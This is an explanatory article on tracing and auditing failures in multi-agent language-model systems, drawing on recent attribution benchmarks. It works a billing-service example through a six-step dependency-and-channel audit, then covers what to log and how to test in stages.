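Most of these benchmarks assume that each failure has one decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about how to do the task. An expert who thinks the team should have searched the web first will blame a different step from one who thinks it was fine to start by writing code.

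In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain all the errors, though, because TraceElephant's experts agreed fairly well on steps and the method still missed the agreed step more than two thirds of the time. In and colleagues suggest asking several models from different families and ranking the steps by how many models choose them. In their tests, this matched the experts' ranking somewhat better than any single model did.

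Looking for a single culprit is even less useful when the failure comes from a specification gap. Suppose the schema worker decides at step 3 to store amounts in cents, the API worker assumes decimal dollars at step 5, and the orchestrator joins the parts at step 9. Neither worker broke an instruction. If blame falls on the step that created the conflict, the API worker is responsible, but only because it acted second. If an investigator replays the run and changes one choice at a time, changing either worker's choice fixes the failure, so both are responsible. If blame falls on whoever should have prevented the conflict, the orchestrator is responsible, either for its briefs or for not testing the parts together.

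A review form can allow for more than one cause. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) lists nine kinds of cause, including agents, contracts, the environment and governance, and lets a reviewer record one primary cause and several contributing ones. For the billing failure, the most useful entry would be the missing agreement about amounts, because writing that agreement down prevents the failure next time. An auditor could have noticed it was missing before any worker started.

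### A structural audit

Attribution benchmarks don't test that kind of foresight. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that Who&When Pro starts from a failed run, so it doesn't include an audit of the system beforehand. Research on dependencies and communication suggests what such an audit should contain. The audit has six steps and uses the same two tables as the billing example, one for the job and one for the team.

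1. **List the dependencies.** For each pair of parts, ask whether a change in one could require a change in the other. If the job involves existing code, look both for functions that call each other and for files that have often changed together. Then let the workers inspect the files and add to the list before they change anything.

2. **List the channels.** Include direct messages, shared files and anything the orchestrator passes on. Count a relay through another agent only if that agent's instructions make it responsible for the information. Otherwise every dependency in a centralized team will look covered, since any worker could in principle reach any other through the orchestrator. If the configuration is unavailable, a tool such as MAScope can infer the topology from a trace. Liu and colleagues note that the result can serve for later runs as long as the structure stays the same.

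3. **Mark the dependencies that have no channel.** The share that do have one is the team's congruence.

4. **Find shared choices that no brief settles.** Look for terms that appear in two briefs without a definition in either, such as "amount". The auditor can also ask each worker separately how it would handle the matter and compare the answers.

5. **Find claims that nobody has to verify.** For each fact that one worker will pass to another, write down where it comes from and who must compare it with a source outside the team. This step is needed even when the workers' answers agree.

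6. **Rank the findings by how much lies downstream.** A wrong decision in a part that many others depend on can spoil more work, so it should get attention first.

### Auditing the billing job

The billing job has four dependencies: the API and the tests each depend on the schema, and the tests and the documentation each depend on the API. Suppose the API and tests workers can message each other, while the schema and documentation workers report only to the orchestrator, which has no instructions to relay anything. Only the tests' dependency on the API has a channel, so congruence is 1/4, or 0.25. If the builder tells the orchestrator to send the finished schema to the API worker, a second dependency has a channel and congruence rises to 0.5.

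The tests depend on the schema, but nothing yet ensures that the tests worker receives it. The API worker could pass it on, but its instructions don't include this step. The tests worker may therefore create a stand-in database, and its tests may pass there but fail on the real one. Someone has to run the tests against the database that the schema worker produced.

The documentation's dependency on the API also has no channel, so the documentation worker may describe a field that the API doesn't return. To check for this, someone should send every example request in the guide to the finished API and compare the replies with those the guide describes.

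Two more relays would raise congruence to 1 but would not fix other problems. No brief specifies how to store an amount. The orchestrator's relay will tell the API worker what the schema worker chose, but this helps only if the API worker waits for it, and the choice may still be wrong for yen. No one has to check the rule for rounding half cents, either. The next table ranks all four findings, and its middle column counts the other parts that a wrong decision could affect.

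| Finding | Other parts downstream | Check |
|---|---|---|
| **No brief settles how to store amounts** | 3 | Decide before work starts, using one example in dollars and one in yen |
| **Nobody has to verify the rounding rule** | 3 | Compare it with the company's accounts |
| **The tests have no channel from the schema** | 0 | Run the tests against the real database |
| **The documentation has no channel from the API** | 0 | Send the guide's examples to the finished API |

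Ranking the parts only by how many others depend on them would underrate the tests. No other part in the table depends on the tests, but a wrong test can hide errors in both the schema and the API, so the tests come before the documentation. The count also leaves out people outside the team, such as the developers who will rely on the guide. It gives a reasonable order in which to look for problems, but it is a poor measure of how much harm each problem would do.

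### What to log

The audit treats the API's dependency on the schema as covered, but the relay of the schema to the API worker may still fail during the run. The auditor can confirm that the schema arrived only if the log shows what the API worker received. Many logs record whether each step succeeded but not enough detail to explain a failure.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, measured how log detail affects fault tracing, using 312 artificial runs, 216 of which contained a fault. In a faulty run, a component picks a reference to the wrong record. The reference is valid, so nothing looks wrong until a later step uses it to update that record. Given the full log, five language models identified the step where the fault began between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. Given only generic fields compatible with OpenTelemetry, a common logging standard, they still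 detected nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time.

Removing the content of the agents' decisions reduced accuracy to zero for every model. The drop was this large because Zhu and Pu made the faulty runs in pairs that differed only in where the wrong decision occurred, so the two logs in a pair looked identical without the decisions. Ordinary failures may leave other clues, but the schema worker's choice of cents is a similar fault because it looks fine until another part uses it.

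In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues found that hiding the inputs each agent received lowered accuracy in naming the faulty step from 30% to 19%. Hiding the description of the agents and the system lowered it to 23%, and hiding both lowered it to 17%. They also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers can't reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. Builders can record the inputs without rewriting their agents. Chen and colleagues did this by placing a small program between the agents and the language model to save every request and reply.

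An auditor of the billing job would need at least four kinds of record.

| Record | What it lets the auditor find out |
|---|---|
| **Each brief exactly as the orchestrator sent it** | Whether any brief specified how to store amounts |
| **Each message as the receiving agent got it** | Whether the API worker had the schema before it wrote code, and what the relay left out |
| **The assumptions each worker stated** | Whether the rounding rule was a guess |
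| **Each approval, with the approver, the version and the evidence** | Whether the reviewer compared the rule with the accounts or only with the tests |

The brief should require workers to list their assumptions. A worker will list only the assumptions it recognises, so an empty list doesn't mean it made none. The record of approvals needs to include the version approved, because a worker may change its part after a reviewer has approved it.

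Even a detailed log can fit more than one explanation. Zhu and Pu gave five models identical logs from faults that began in different places, so the right response was to decline to name a cause. When told to answer only if the evidence pointed to one origin, three of the models gave fewer unsupported answers, with reductions of 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points. The other two named a cause every time. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore ask which entries support its answer and accept "undetermined" as a result.

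Barke and colleagues warn that traces may contain sensitive information. The billing team's detailed logs would include customers' invoices, so the company would have to decide who can read the logs and how long to keep them.

### Testing in stages

The tables identify where failures could occur, but only testing can show how often they do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on this testing for organisations that control all the agents in a system. The report, written at Gradient Institute with support from the Australian government, recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the system's exposure to real consequences. It also recommends combining several kinds of evidence, because researchers don't yet understand language models well enough to rely on one kind of test. The evidence can include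 simulations, data from real operation, comparisons with a baseline, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail.

For the billing job, the company could begin by testing the pipeline on invented invoices that include half cents and amounts in yen. It could then recalculate last year's invoices and compare the results with its records. This would reveal the wrong rounding rule but not an error with yen, because the old invoices are all in dollars. After that, the company could bill a few real customers in new currencies and have a person approve each invoice. It could also run a single agent on the whole job as a baseline, to see whether the team's extra handoffs are worth their risks.

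Reid and colleagues describe six ways multi-agent systems fail. A structural audit is most useful for communication failures and for what they call cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's error spreads to the rest. It can also catch an agent that is wrong about what another knows, such as an orchestrator that assumes the tests worker has seen the schema.

The tables are less help with the other three because they don't show whether agents on similar models will all fail on the same input, whether a reviewer will go along with an error that the others accept, or whether agents with different goals will work against each other. The company has to test for these directly, for example by giving the reviewer a wrong rounding rule that every other worker appears to support.

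Reid and colleagues cover how to find failure modes and analyse how likely they are. They leave each organisation to decide which risks are acceptable, because that depends on how it uses the system. Similarly, the billing team's auditor can say that two errors would each reach three other parts, but the company has to decide whether overcharging a customer is worse than delaying the launch.

### Faults that the audit can miss

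Latent dependencies are the most serious limitation. An audit before the work started might well have missed the one in Lyu and colleagues' Lua interpreter. The auditor should update the dependency table after the workers have inspected the files, and again whenever a joint test fails where the table lists no dependency. Companies that run similar jobs repeatedly can reuse the table, which gives the auditor some of the memory that agents lack.

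A channel can also go unused, as when the phone-service agent in MAST's example never told its supervisor the username format. Congruence calculated from the configuration would still include that channel. After a run, the auditor can recalculate it, counting a dependency as covered only if the log contains a relevant message for it. If congruence falls from 0.5 to 0.25, one of the planned channels carried no relevant message.

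Some teams change during a run. Captain-Agent, one of the three systems in TraceElephant, assembles its team for each task and keeps planning as it works. Chen and colleagues found that its decisive failures were spread throughout the run, while those of the two fixed-design systems were concentrated in the early steps. An auditor can't make an accurate table of channels before a Captain-Agent run, because the team doesn't exist yet. The auditor would have to make a new table each time the system adds an agent or divides the work again, or rebuild the tables from the log afterwards.

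Finally, the audit needs testing. Who&When, TraceElephant and AgentRx measure how well someone can explain a failure that has already happened, so their results don't show whether a structural audit finds more faults than inspecting parts at random. A simple test could compare the two directly. Suppose a job has 40 dependencies, five of them faulty, and an inspector has time to examine eight. Choosing eight at random would find one fault on average. To do better, the audit's eight highest-ranked dependencies would have to average clearly more than one fault over many jobs.

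The comparison should also include a ranking of the parts by how much each has changed or how often it has failed, since these records predicted defects well in human projects and are easier to collect. The faults would have to be ones the agents made themselves. If researchers planted faults at dependencies without a channel, the audit would find them because of where they were planted.
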